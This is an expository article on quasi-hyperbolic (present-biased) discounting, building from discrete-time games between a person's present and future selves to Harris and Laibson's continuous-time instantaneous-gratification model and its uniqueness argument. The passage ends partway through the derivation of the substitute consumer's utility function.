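# Quasi-hyperbolic discounting in continuous time: solving the game between a person's present and future selves

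## Why planning with present bias is a game between selves

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person gives full weight to present utility and reduces the weight on all later utility by one extra factor, on top of ordinary discounting. Such a person wants to be patient starting tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, wants to put it off another day. Economists use this model to study under-saving, credit-card debt, procrastination and addiction.

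Someone who foresees the conflict cannot simply choose the best plan, because their future selves will not carry it out. Their behaviour is instead an equilibrium of a game between their present and future selves. When the person makes decisions once per period, this game often has many equilibria, or equilibria in which behaviour changes abruptly for no apparent reason. Harris and Laibson (2012) showed in *Instantaneous Gratification* that a continuous-time version of a standard saving problem reduces to a single differential equation with a unique solution.

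### Discounting and broken plans

A discount function D(t) gives today's weight on a unit of utility that arrives t periods from now. Under exponential discounting, D(t) = δᵗ, with δ a little below 1, so each further period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. This makes it hard to describe someone who is impatient today but patient about next year. Laibson (2018) shows in *Intertemporal Choice Theory* that at a discount of 1% a day, 100 units of utility a year away are worth about 2.6 today, while at 5% a year, a one-day delay barely reduces their value.

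Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one parameter. The person at date t maximises

$$U_t = u(c_t)+\beta\left[\delta u(c_{t+1})+\delta^2 u(c_{t+2})+\delta^3 u(c_{t+3})+\cdots\right],\qquad 0<\beta\le 1,$$

where c is consumption and u the utility it yields. The factor β is the present bias, and β = 1 means no bias. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1 the weights run 1, ½, ½, ½ and so on: all the impatience sits between now and the next period. The formula comes from Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, who had generations in mind, each caring about its descendants but controlling only its own saving. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, moved it inside a single person, as a tractable stand-in for the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to animal and human choices.

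Suppose exercise lowers utility by 6 units on the day and raises it by 8 later, again with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½·8 = −2, so the person stays home. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½(−6 + 8) = 1, so the person plans to go tomorrow. A day later the calculation is the same, and the person stays home again.

Before the quasi-hyperbolic formula was introduced, Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will keep confirming it. At date τ, the person weights utility at date t by D(t − τ). The person will keep confirming the plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as τ advances. This requires D to fall at a constant proportional rate, which happens only under exponential discounting. Strotz attributed inconsistency to how the weights depend on delay, not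 to how they depend on the calendar date. For example, a person can consistently care more about champagne on a birthday than on other days, because the birthday's date is fixed.

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the person's trade-off between two consecutive future dates changes when the earlier one arrives. At date t, the rate at which the person would trade consumption at t+1 for consumption at t+2 is u′(cₜ₊₁)/(δu′(cₜ₊₂)), because β multiplies the utility from both dates and cancels. At t+1, the rate is u′(cₜ₊₁)/(βδu′(cₜ₊₂)), because t+1 is now the present and β multiplies only the utility from t+2.

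### One cake and three kinds of agent

Suppose a person has a cake of size 1 to eat over three periods, with logarithmic utility, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Call the person in period 1 "self 1", and so on. Self 1 maximises ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ and wants to eat 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Self 2 inherits half the cake but maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, and so eats two thirds of that half (0.33) and leaves 0.17.

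What happens depends on whether self 1 can bind self 2 and, failing that, on whether self 1 sees the revision coming.

| Agent | Expects to eat | Eats |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Naive | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Sophisticated | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |

Strotz described all three agents. He called the naive one a "spendthrift" and distinguished two strategies for people with more insight, precommitment and consistent planning. Self 1 would give up about 3% of the cake for a contract that held self 2 to the plan. Strotz himself gave up interest by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, and he saw Christmas savings clubs as the same kind of commitment device. He explained that such devices are not more common because people value keeping their options open when tastes and opportunities are uncertain. The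 rest of the theory mostly concerns the sophisticated agent, who knows that no such contract binds later selves.

It looks odd that the naive and the sophisticated agent eat the same amount in period 1. The sophisticated self 1 knows that self 2 will eat two thirds of the remainder, and so maximises

$$\ln c_1+\tfrac12\ln\!\big[\tfrac23(1-c_1)\big]+\tfrac12\ln\!\big[\tfrac13(1-c_1)\big].$$

The fractions come out of the logarithms as constants. They make self 1 worse off but do not change what another crumb saved is worth, and the answer is again 0.50. This is special to logarithmic utility. The usual wider family is constant relative risk aversion,

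$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho},\qquad\text{with } u(c)=\ln c \text{ when } \rho=1,$$

in which ρ measures how sharply the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. A high ρ makes a person keen to keep consumption even. With ρ = 2 the naive agent eats 0.414 of the cake in period 1 and the sophisticated one 0.411; with ρ = 0.5 the figures are 0.667 and 0.690. So foresight can make a present-biased person save more or less. Self 2's bad split lowers the return on anything self 1 saves, which is a reason to eat now, and it also leaves the last period poor, which is a reason to save. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, prove that above ρ = 1 the sophisticated agent always saves the larger share, whatever the discount function. Their proof needs consumption to be proportional to wealth, and the result fails once risky wages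 or borrowing limits bend that relation.

### The game and its equilibrium

The cake problem is a small game whose players are the selves, each of whom controls consumption in one period and cares about all the later ones. Solving it backwards from self 3 gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every self does the best it can given what later selves will actually do. Strotz, who did not have this definition, calculated the consistent plan by holding fixed the amount each self passes on and letting the self choose only the timing of consumption within a short spell of control. This leaves out the most important decision, how much to pass to a successor with different priorities. The result depends only on the slope of the discount function at zero delay, so the method does not work for a function that drops by a jump at that point, where it has no slope.

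With an infinite horizon there is no last self to start from, and strategies could depend on anything in the past. The usual restriction is Markov-perfect equilibrium, a concept that Harris and Laibson take from Maskin and Tirole. Strategies may depend only on information that directly affects what the players can do or what they get. In a saving problem with stable income and returns, that leaves current wealth x. Past spending, past shocks and the date all drop out. The equilibrium is stationary if, in addition, every self uses the same rule c(x). If R is the gross return on savings and y next period's income, a stationary Markov-perfect equilibrium is a rule that solves

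$$c(x)\in\arg\max_{c}\;u(c)+\beta\delta\,E\,v\big(R(x-c)+y\big),$$

$$v(x)=u(c(x))+\delta\,E\,v\big(R(x-c(x))+y\big).$$

Here v is the continuation value, the worth of the future path without β. The current value w, which the self in control maximises, is the worth of the same path with β applied to everything after today:

$$w(x)=u(c(x))+\beta\delta\,E\,v\big(R(x-c(x))+y\big).$$

When β = 1, the two functions are the same and the problem is ordinary dynamic programming. When β is below 1, each self maximises one function while its predecessors care about the other. The standard proof that repeated calculation converges to a unique answer relies on a contraction property, which the present-biased problem does not always have.

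The Markov restriction rules out self-punishment. Without it, every self could follow the rule "save a tenth of income unless an earlier self has failed to, in which case spend freely". A tempted self might then hold back, because a single lapse would end all later saving. A Markov strategy cannot include this rule, because two selves with the same wealth and preferences would behave differently solely because of an earlier lapse.

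Restricting attention to Markov-perfect equilibria excludes personal rules of this kind, although people do keep them. Laibson built an earlier model in which consumers set up rewards and punishments to motivate their later selves. The restriction leaves a problem with one state variable and far fewer equilibria to sort through, but it does not by itself guarantee a unique equilibrium. Krusell and Smith found multiple Markov-perfect equilibria in a deterministic discrete-time model.

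### Saving to steer the next self

The harder trouble with discrete time is that a self can use wealth to manipulate its successor. Where the consumption rule is smooth, the equations above combine into what Harris and Laibson elsewhere call a generalised Euler equation, which Laibson derives in the 2018 lecture:

$$u'(c_t)=R\,E\Big[\big\{\beta\delta\,c'(x_{t+1})+\delta\,(1-c'(x_{t+1}))\big\}\,u'(c_{t+1})\Big].$$

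The slope c′(x) is the share of one more unit of wealth that the next self would spend. Today's self discounts the part spent at βδ but the part saved at only δ, because today's self thinks the next self saves too little and so values any extra saving. The return on saving therefore depends on how the next self will respond. If the next self would spend all of an extra unit, today's self is very impatient. If the next self would spend less when richer, so that c′ is negative, the term in braces exceeds δ, and today's self saves more eagerly than a person with no present bias.

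A borrowing limit is enough to cause this. Suppose there are still three periods, with logarithmic utility, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The interest rate is zero, and the person receives a pension of 1 in period 3 but cannot borrow against it. Self 2, holding wealth s, spends all of it when s is below 2. Above 2, self 2 spends only two thirds of each extra unit and saves the rest. For self 1, the marginal value of saving therefore jumps from 0.25 to 0.33 at s = 2, where one would expect it to keep falling.

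Self 1 responds by never leaving self 2 with an amount near that point. With wealth just below 5.42, self 1 consumes 3.61 and leaves 1.81, which self 2 spends entirely. If wealth rises to just above 5.42, self 1 cuts consumption by 11%, to 3.21, and leaves 2.21, enough for self 2 to save a little.

A self 0, who moves before self 1, faces a successor whose spending drops abruptly at 5.42. The drop benefits self 0, whose continuation value jumps up at that point. Self 0 therefore has a reason to save just enough to push self 1 past 5.42, which puts new jumps into self 0's own spending rule that a still earlier self can exploit. Laibson described this sequence in 1997. The self two periods from the end faces a nonconvex choice set and behaves discontinuously, and the self before that inherits the discontinuity in its payoffs. Backward induction, the method for solving the game, multiplies these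 irregularities at each step.

These effects can be large. Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, report a model with yearly periods and β = 0.5 in which, at some wealth levels, a one-penny windfall lowers the year's consumption by roughly 40%. Hardly anyone believes that people behave this way. Full naivety removes the problem, because a naive agent sees no reason to influence its later selves, but Harris and Laibson (2003), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, an early draft of their later article, point out that the problem returns with any partial awareness. Laibson (1997) avoided it, in a model with an illiquid asset, by restricting income to a band. With logarithmic utility, β = 2/3 and δR = 1, income could never exceed one and a half times its lowest level.

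The discrete-time model is still useful for some purposes. *Saving and Dissaving With Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cao and Werning, 2018) gives conditions under which all Markov equilibria imply the same direction of saving at all wealth levels. Whether the person saves or runs wealth down depends on how the interest rate compares with a threshold built from the impatience parameters. Predicting how much a household will spend out of a tax rebate, however, requires the consumption function itself.

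### The tools of continuous time

In continuous time, wealth x is a stock and consumption c is a flow, a rate per unit of time. Over a short interval dt, wealth earning a return μ, with labour income y, changes by

$$dx=(\mu x+y-c)\,dt.$$

A person with any wealth can consume at any finite rate for a short enough time. Consumption c is limited only when wealth x is zero and the person cannot borrow, and then it cannot exceed income y.

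Risk enters through Brownian motion z, a path that moves continuously but unpredictably. Its change over an interval of length dt is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, and is independent of everything before. If returns have volatility σ,

$$dx=(\mu x+y-c)\,dt+\sigma x\,dz.$$

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation does the job that the recursive equation for v does in discrete time. Take first a consumer without present bias who discounts at the constant rate γ = −ln δ. Over a short interval the consumer collects u(c)dt and then holds a slightly different amount of wealth, discounted by 1 − γdt. Expanding the value function around x, and keeping the second-order term because the squared shock has average size σ²x²dt, gives

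$$\gamma v(x)=\max_c\Big\{u(c)+(\mu x+y-c)\,v'(x)+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\,v''(x)\Big\}.$$

We can think of v as the price of an asset. The left side of the equation is the return a holder requires. The right side is the dividend u(c) plus the expected capital gain. That gain is the drift in wealth times the slope of v, plus a correction for risk that depends on the curvature of v. Away from the borrowing limit, the best c satisfies u′(c) = v′(x), so an extra unit of wealth is worth the same whether it is spent or kept.

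Present bias cannot be added directly to this equation, because the usual test for an equilibrium fails in continuous time. In discrete time, the test lets a single self deviate for one period. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of such problems, explains that in continuous time, changing an action at one instant does not alter the path of wealth or anybody's payoff, so no self can gain or lose by deviating. One solution is to let the self hold control for a short interval and check that the gain per unit of time is not positive as the interval shrinks. Harris and Laibson instead give each self a present of positive but random length, and let that length go to zero only after writing down the equations for the game.

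## Setting up the model with a present of random length

In discrete time, the present is the current period, so it lasts exactly one period. Continuous time has no periods, so the modeler has to choose how long the present lasts before the extra discount factor β applies to utility.

### When the present ends

The most direct way to translate quasi-hyperbolic discounting into continuous time is to put the drop in weight at a fixed delay. Barro's *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (1999) gave utility the weight e^(−γt) up to a delay T and βe^(−γt) after it. Barro found the "odd discrete jump" at T unappealing and preferred a smooth alternative with a discount rate of γ + be^(−gt) at delay t. This rate starts at γ + b, and its excess over γ decays at the constant rate g.

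Luttmer and Mariotti (2003), in *Subjective Discounting in an Exchange Economy*, multiplied an exponential by a generalised hyperbola:

$$D(t)=(1+zt)^{-a/z}\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

The discount rate, γ + a/(1+zt), falls from γ + a to γ as the delay t grows, and it falls sooner when z is higher. If a and z both go to infinity, with a = −z ln β/ln z, the discount function converges to βe^(−γt) at every positive delay, so it drops from 1 to β immediately after the present instant.

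Harris and Laibson keep Barro's sudden drop but make its date random. Over any short interval dt the present ends with probability λdt, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it lasts longer than t is then e^(−λt), and its average length is 1/λ. With time in years, λ = 12 means an average present of one month. If τ is the length that the present turns out to have, the discount function is

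$$D(t)=\begin{cases}e^{-\gamma t} & \text{if } t<\tau,\\ \beta e^{-\gamma t} & \text{if } t\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

The same construction works for money as well as utility: *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) applies it to cash flows.

The present ends at a random date because a fixed date would make the model harder to solve. Suppose one self controlled consumption for exactly a month. Halfway through, that self would have two weeks of full-weight utility left, and on the last day only one day. The best consumption would therefore depend on both wealth and the time left, and the value functions would satisfy partial differential equations in both variables.

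Because the arrival rate λ is constant, how long a present has already lasted does not affect how much longer it will last. A present that has lasted for a time s lasts at least a further t with probability e^(−λ(s+t))/e^(−λs) = e^(−λt), the same as for a new one. The self in control therefore faces the same problem whenever wealth x is the same, so a single rule c(x) can apply to every self at every moment.

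### The expected discount function

A self who does not know when the present will end can average over the possibilities. With probability e^(−λt) the present is still running at delay t, and the weight is e^(−γt). Otherwise the weight is βe^(−γt). The expected discount function is therefore

$$\bar D(t)=e^{-\lambda t}e^{-\gamma t}+(1-e^{-\lambda t})\,\beta e^{-\gamma t}=(1-\beta)e^{-(\gamma+\lambda)t}+\beta e^{-\gamma t}.$$

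Although every realisation of D has a jump, its average is smooth. The average is a weighted sum of two exponentials, one falling at the fast rate γ + λ, with weight 1 − β, and one falling at the long-run rate γ, with weight β. Discounting is ordinary exponential if β = 1, because the jump then has size zero, or if λ = 0, because the jump then never happens.

The discount rate at delay t is the proportional speed at which this function falls:

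$$-\frac{\bar D'(t)}{\bar D(t)}=\gamma+\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,(1-\beta)e^{-\gamma t}}{\bar D(t)}.$$

In the fraction, λe^(−λt) is the probability per unit of time that the drop comes at t, and (1−β)e^(−γt) is its size. The discount rate starts at γ + λ(1−β) and falls toward γ at long delays, because the drop has almost certainly happened by then. With β = 0.7, γ = 0.1 and λ = 12, the rate starts at 0.1 + 12 × 0.3 = 3.7 a year, or about 1% a day. The table compares this case with a present of exactly one month and with a present that lasts only an instant.

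| Delay | Weight, present of exactly one month | Expected weight, random present averaging one month | Discount rate per year, random present | Weight, instantaneous present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3.70 | 1 |
| Half a month | 0.996 | 0.878 | 2.58 | 0.697 |
| Two months | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.76 | 0.688 |
| Six months | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.11 | 0.666 |
| One year | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.10 | 0.633 |

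As λ grows, the initial discount rate grows without limit, but the excess of the discount rate over γ, summed over all delays, stays at −ln β, which is 0.36 here. A higher λ concentrates this excess closer to the present. In the limit, the weight is 1 at a delay of zero and βe^(−γt) at every positive delay, the same function that Luttmer and Mariotti reach from their hyperbola.

The way the present ends can have very little effect on behaviour. Barro showed that a person with logarithmic utility who cannot commit but can borrow against future wages consumes a constant fraction of wealth, including those wages, each year. The fraction is one divided by the area under the discount function. That area is 7.02 for both of the one-month presents in the table and 7.00 for the instantaneous one, so the person consumes 14.2% of wealth a year with either one-month present and 14.3% with the instantaneous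 one.

The random date makes the mathematics easier even in simple problems. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, also looked for a solution in which the person consumes a constant fraction of wealth, assuming constant relative risk aversion ρ ≠ 1, a constant interest rate and no borrowing limit. When the drop comes after a fixed delay, the unknown fraction appears both inside and outside an exponential in their equilibrium condition. Using the expected discount function for a random date instead reduces the condition to a quadratic equation in that fraction.

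### Selves with random spans, or a self for every instant

Harris and Laibson describe the players in two ways. In their main version, self 0 takes control and keeps it for a random time τ₀. Self 1, whose present lasts τ₁, then takes over, followed by self 2, and so on. These lengths are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Each self controls consumption for exactly as long as its present lasts, so it gives full weight to the utility from that consumption and multiplies the utility from its successors' consumption by β.

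In the other version, a new self arrives at every instant and controls only that instant. Each self in this continuum applies the expected discount function, so its preferences are not random.

The two versions give the same behaviour because a plan that is best at the start of a self's random span is still best later in it. At every moment of its control, the self gives full weight to utility until the handover and a fraction β of that weight afterwards, and the expected wait for the handover is always 1/λ. Replacing the single self with a stream of momentary decision-makers who have the same preferences therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. These decision-makers don't know when the handover will come, but its date is independent of asset returns, so each can average over the possible dates, which gives the expected discount function.

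Harris and Laibson use random spans because the resulting model needs only standard mathematical tools and reaches the instantaneous present in a single limit, λ → ∞. A model with a self for every instant, such as Ekeland and Lazrak's, also needs the limit described earlier, in which a short interval of control shrinks to zero.

Luttmer and Mariotti point out that this procedure can lose the drop in the discount function. Suppose a self can commit for a short period, and the discount function drops to β immediately after a delay of zero. If utility during the commitment period has a weight of 1, the drop still matters in the limit as the period shrinks to zero. If the self instead applies the factor β within its own period, the drop has no effect in the limit. Only utility at a delay of exactly zero is then not multiplied by β, and a single instant adds nothing to an integral over time. Since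 β multiplies everything the self can affect, it cancels, and the result is a time-consistent consumer with discount rate γ. The present therefore needs a positive length while one sets up the game, even if the case of interest is an instantaneous present.

### The saving problem

Harris and Laibson apply these preferences to the saving problem with risky returns introduced earlier, over an infinite horizon and with constant labour income y > 0:

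$$dx=(\mu x+y-c)\,dt+\sigma x\,dz.$$

The person cannot borrow, so consumption cannot exceed y when wealth is zero. This makes the problem harder than Barro's or Luttmer and Mariotti's. Luttmer and Mariotti consider only rules that make consumption proportional to wealth, and Barro solves the logarithmic case by guessing such a rule, with future income counted as wealth. People who cannot borrow against their income cannot follow Barro's rule when their wealth is low. Risky income matters less for the problem's structure. Harris and Laibson leave it out to keep the notation simple, and note that lump-sum bonuses arriving at a constant rate would not change their results. Income that varied with the date would require a second state variable.

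Suppose every self follows the rule c(x). The continuation value discounts the resulting utility at γ alone:

$$v(x)=E\int_0^\infty e^{-\gamma t}\,u(c(x_t))\,dt,\qquad x_0=x.$$

The current value counts utility in full until the handover at τ, and then β times the continuation value of whatever wealth remains:

$$w(x)=E\left[\int_0^\tau e^{-\gamma t}\,u(c(x_t))\,dt+\beta e^{-\gamma\tau}v(x_\tau)\right].$$

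The equilibrium concept is the same as in discrete time, except that a self can depart from the common rule for its whole span of control. It is enough to check departures to other rules that depend only on wealth, because a self whose successors respond only to wealth gains nothing by basing its consumption on the past.

### Deriving the equations for v and w

The continuation value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of a time-consistent consumer, but without the maximisation:

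$$\gamma v=u(c)+(\mu x+y-c)\,v'+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\,v''.$$

The equation for v only adds up the utility that results from the rule c, which the selves choose for reasons other than maximizing v.

For the current value there are two possible outcomes over a short interval dt. With probability e^(−λdt) the same self is still in control and has w(x + dx). Otherwise a new self has taken over, and the outgoing self has βv(x + dx):

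$$w(x)=u(c)\,dt+e^{-\lambda dt}E\big[e^{-\gamma dt}w(x+dx)\big]+(1-e^{-\lambda dt})E\big[e^{-\gamma dt}\beta v(x+dx)\big].$$

Expanding v and w around x, as in the derivation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and replacing 1 − e^(−λdt) by λdt gives

$$\gamma w=u(c)+(\mu x+y-c)\,w'+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\,w''+\lambda(\beta v-w).$$

The only new term is λ(βv − w). We can treat w as the price of an asset that turns, at rate λ, into another asset worth βv. The term is then the expected gain or loss per unit of time from the switch.

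For example, if utility flows at a constant one unit a year, with β = 0.7, γ = 0.1 and λ = 12, the continuation value is 1/0.1 = 10. Wealth plays no role, so the equation for w reduces to 0.1w = 1 + 12(7 − w), which gives w = 7.025. At the handover, the self's value falls by 0.025, from w to 0.7 × 10 = 7. This drop equals the expected value of the extra weight the self gives to utility during its own short present.

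If utility is negative, as it is under constant relative risk aversion with ρ above 1, the handover raises the current value, because multiplying a negative number by β brings it closer to zero. This doesn't affect how much the person consumes. Adding a constant to u shifts v and w by constants without changing their slopes, and consumption depends only on the slope of one of them.

To see which slope, consider the self's choice of c. It maximises the right-hand side of the equation for w, where c appears only in u(c) and in −cw′. The self therefore maximises u(c) − cw′(x), and with positive wealth the solution satisfies

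$$u'(c)=w'(x).$$

The slope of w appears here, rather than the slope of v, because the self who saves a unit now will almost certainly still control it an instant later. The probability that a new self takes over during an interval dt is λdt, which goes to zero as the interval shrinks. Later selves affect the choice indirectly, through the term βv in the equation for w.

At zero wealth the borrowing limit may prevent this equality. The condition becomes

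$$u'(c)=\max\{u'(y),\,w'(0)\}.$$

If ρ = 2, then u′(c) = 1/c². With an income of 1 and w′(0) = 0.64, the person would like to consume 1.25 but can consume only 1. If w′(0) = 1.56 instead, the person consumes 0.8 and starts to save.

The three unknown functions depend on one another. The rule c determines v, v enters the equation for w, and the slope of w determines c.

### Why two functions are enough

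With a self for every instant, one can write an equation that holds for any discount function D. Let V(t, x) be the value to today's self of all consumption from delay t onwards, if wealth at that delay is x. Harris and Laibson show that

$$0=D(t)\,u(c(x))+\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+(\mu x+y-c(x))\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial x^2},$$

and that, at positive wealth, u′(c(x)) equals the slope of V with respect to x at t = 0. This is a partial differential equation in delay and wealth, and in general there is no way to remove the delay.

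For the expected discount function there is one:

$$V(t,x)=e^{-(\gamma+\lambda)t}\,w(x)+(1-e^{-\lambda t})\,\beta e^{-\gamma t}\,v(x).$$

Wealth x is worth w(x) if the present is still running at t and βv(x) if it has ended. Delay affects only the weights on these two functions. Substituting this weighted sum into the partial differential equation splits it into the two ordinary differential equations for v and w. Luttmer and Mariotti's hyperbolic discount function is a mixture of infinitely many exponentials, so two functions of wealth would not be enough.

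In an earlier draft, Harris and Laibson stated that a rule is an equilibrium of one version of the game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the other. They claim less in the final article. The substitution shows that every solution of the equations for v and w yields a solution of the partial differential equation, but they leave open whether that equation has other solutions, of a different form.

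### Bounds on the values, and Theorem 1

A second-order differential equation usually needs two boundary conditions. One comes from requiring the equations and the condition on consumption to hold at x = 0. The other has to apply at high wealth, where the equations alone allow solutions that don't correspond to any stream of utility, much like a bubble in an asset price. Harris and Laibson exclude these solutions with upper and lower bounds on v and w.

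Suppose first that utility has a finite lower bound u(0). The worst possible outcome is to receive u(0) for ever, so

$$v\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\,u(0),\qquad w\ge\frac{\gamma+\beta\lambda}{\gamma(\gamma+\lambda)}\,u(0).$$

The two coefficients are the areas under e^(−γt) and under the expected discount function, 10 and 7.025 with the numbers used above.

The upper bound on v is the value function of a time-consistent consumer with the same utility function and discount rate γ. That consumer maximises what v measures, so no equilibrium rule can give a higher v. The same bound can fail for w when utility is negative, because multiplying a negative number by β raises it. Harris and Laibson therefore bound w by the value function of a time-consistent consumer with utility u + max{0, −u(0)}, which is never negative and never below u or βu.

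Theorem 1 of the article covers utility functions with a finite lower bound. For these, a consumption rule c is a stationary Markov-perfect equilibrium of the present-future model if and only if there are functions v and w that, together with c, satisfy the two differential equations, the condition on consumption and the bounds at every x ≥ 0. Finding an equilibrium among infinitely many selves therefore reduces to finding three functions of one variable. The theorem does not establish that such functions exist or are unique.

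Assuming a lower bound on utility excludes some of the most common utility functions. Under constant relative risk aversion, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero whenever ρ is at least 1, which includes logarithmic utility. The game then has absurd equilibria, such as one in which no self ever consumes anything. If all later selves will consume nothing, the self in control has a continuation value of minus infinity whatever it does, so it cannot gain by consuming.

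The earlier draft removed such cases by requiring in the definition that v be at least u(y)/γ, the value of consuming labour income for ever. The final article instead separates "pathological" equilibria, in which the current value at zero wealth is minus infinity, from well-behaved ones, in which w has a finite lower bound. For any λ of at least μ − γ, well-behaved equilibria exist, and in each of them w satisfies the lower bound given above with u(y) in place of u(0). Little is lost by discarding the pathological equilibria, because they require each self to pass on wealth to successors who will never use it.

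### What can still go wrong when the present has length

Moving to continuous time removes one defect of the discrete-time model, the jumps in equilibrium consumption as wealth rises, because random asset returns smooth the value functions. According to the earlier draft, however, consumption can still fall over some ranges of wealth. A self still has an extra reason to save if its successor would spend less when richer. This incentive produced the jumps in the three-period example, and here it has the milder effect of making consumption fall continuously as wealth rises over those ranges.

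The equilibrium may also not be unique. Harris and Laibson expect the present-future model to have a finite number of equilibria in general. There is only one when λ is close to zero, since the future then hardly ever arrives, or when β is close to 1, since the handover then changes little. Preferences are nearly time-consistent in both cases. Equilibrium is also unique when λ is very large. Each self's present is then very short, but the conflict between selves remains in full.

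## Shrinking the present to an instant and proving the equilibrium unique

As λ grows, the average length of the present, 1/λ, shrinks toward zero. In the limit, the two differential equations of the present-future model reduce to one, which has a single solution. Harris and Laibson call this limit the instantaneous-gratification model.

### From two value functions to one

The equation for the continuation value v does not contain λ, because v leaves out the extra weight on the present. It therefore keeps its form:

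$$\gamma v=u(c)+(\mu x+y-c)\,v'+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\,v''.$$

The equation for the current value w does contain λ. To see what happens to w, multiply the equation for v by β and subtract it from the equation for w. With q = w − βv, the result is

$$(\gamma+\lambda)\,q=(1-\beta)\,u(c)+(\mu x+y-c)\,q'+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\,q''.$$

So q is the value of the utility stream (1−β)u(c), discounted at the rate γ + λ. It measures how much more weight utility during the present gets in w than in βv.

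As λ goes to infinity, so does the discount rate γ + λ, and the value of the stream goes to zero. In the earlier example with a constant one unit of utility a year, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, the difference q is 0.3/(0.1 + λ). That is 0.025 when the present averages a month and 0.0008 when it averages a day. In the limit,

$$w=\beta v.$$

The condition on consumption does not contain λ either. Replacing w by βv turns it into

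$$u'(c)=\beta v'(x)\ \text{ if } x>0,\qquad u'(c)=\max\{u'(y),\,\beta v'(0)\}\ \text{ if } x=0.$$

This and the equation for v make up the whole model. Setting β = 1 gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of a time-consistent consumer. When β is below 1, the only change is that the consumer multiplies the value of an extra unit of wealth by β before comparing it with the marginal utility of spending. In the present-future model, a self that saves a unit of wealth will almost certainly still control it an instant later. When the present has no length, the unit passes to later selves immediately, so the current self values it at βv′.

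The bounds on v carry over too, and the lower one becomes tighter. A self with no wealth can consume its labour income y until the handover, so

$$w(0)\ge\frac{u(y)+\lambda\beta v(0)}{\gamma+\lambda}.$$

The difference q(0) is at most (1−β)u(y)/(γ+λ), because someone with no wealth who discounts at a rate of at least μ can do no better than live on labour income. Combining the two inequalities gives

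$$w(0)\ge\frac{\gamma+\beta\lambda}{\gamma(\gamma+\lambda)}\,u(y).$$

The right-hand side tends to βu(y)/γ as λ grows. Since w = βv in the limit, v(0) is at least u(y)/γ, the value of consuming labour income for ever. The same bound holds at every wealth level, because a self can always get rid of extra wealth by consuming very fast, so extra wealth can never make it worse off.

### Why the selves still overspend

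The selves still conflict even though w = βv makes every self's current value the same multiple of v, which seems to imply that they all rank future paths in the same order. Each self sets u′(c) = βv′, but consumption maximises v only if u′(c) = v′.

In an online appendix, Harris and Laibson derive the model directly from a self that controls consumption for an instant dt. Its current value is

$$w=\beta v+\Big[u(c)+\beta\big((\mu x+y-c)v'+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2v''-\gamma v\big)\Big]dt.$$

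The first term does not depend on what this self consumes, because an instant of spending at any finite rate leaves wealth almost unchanged. The self's consumption appears only in

$$\big(u(c)-\beta v'c\big)\,dt.$$

This amount is infinitely small, so it drops out of w = βv. But it is the only thing the self controls, so the self maximises it.

Suppose utility is logarithmic, β = 0.5 and v′ = 1. Consuming 1 a year would maximise v, but each self consumes at a rate of 2 a year. The extra spending adds ln 2 = 0.693 units of utility a year but uses up wealth worth 1 unit a year, so it reduces v at a rate of 0.307 a year. The loss is about 0.0008 if the selves overspend for only one day, and about 0.307 if they do so for a year and v′ stays near 1.

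In discrete time, the selves also disagree about welfare, because each gives extra weight to a different period. Here the extra weight applies to no length of time, so Harris and Laibson argue that the model has a single measure of welfare, v, even though behaviour is time-inconsistent. A self that could impose one consumption rule on all selves, including itself, would choose the rule that maximises v. But it cannot impose a rule on the others, and it gains by spending more in its own instant.

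### Substituting consumption out of the equation

Games often have several equilibria, but an optimisation problem has only one value function. Harris and Laibson prove uniqueness by finding an optimisation problem that leads to the same equation for v.

They write utility as

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho},\qquad\text{with } u(c)=\ln c\text{ when }\rho=1.$$

Subtracting the constant does not affect behaviour, and it allows one set of formulas to cover the logarithmic case.

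Let p = v′(x) be the value of an extra unit of wealth. At positive wealth, the condition u′(c) = βp determines consumption from p alone, as c = (βp)^(−1/ρ). Define

$$h(p)=u(c)-pc,\qquad\text{where } u'(c)=\beta p.$$

This is the utility from consuming, less the value of the wealth it uses up. The equation for v becomes

$$\gamma v=(\mu x+y)\,v'+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2\,v''+h(v').$$

Now take a time-consistent consumer with the same income, returns and discount rate γ but a different utility function û. This consumer's equation has the same form, with h replaced by

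$$\hat h(p)=\max_{\hat c}\{\hat u(\hat c)-p\hat c\}.$$

If some û gives ĥ = h, the two consumers have the same equation. A consumer with this û is the substitute consumer.

### Finding the substitute's utility function

We can find û from how h and ĥ respond to a small rise in p. The substitute's ĥ falls by ĉ for each unit that p rises. The substitute also adjusts consumption, but near an optimum a small adjustment has no first-order effect.

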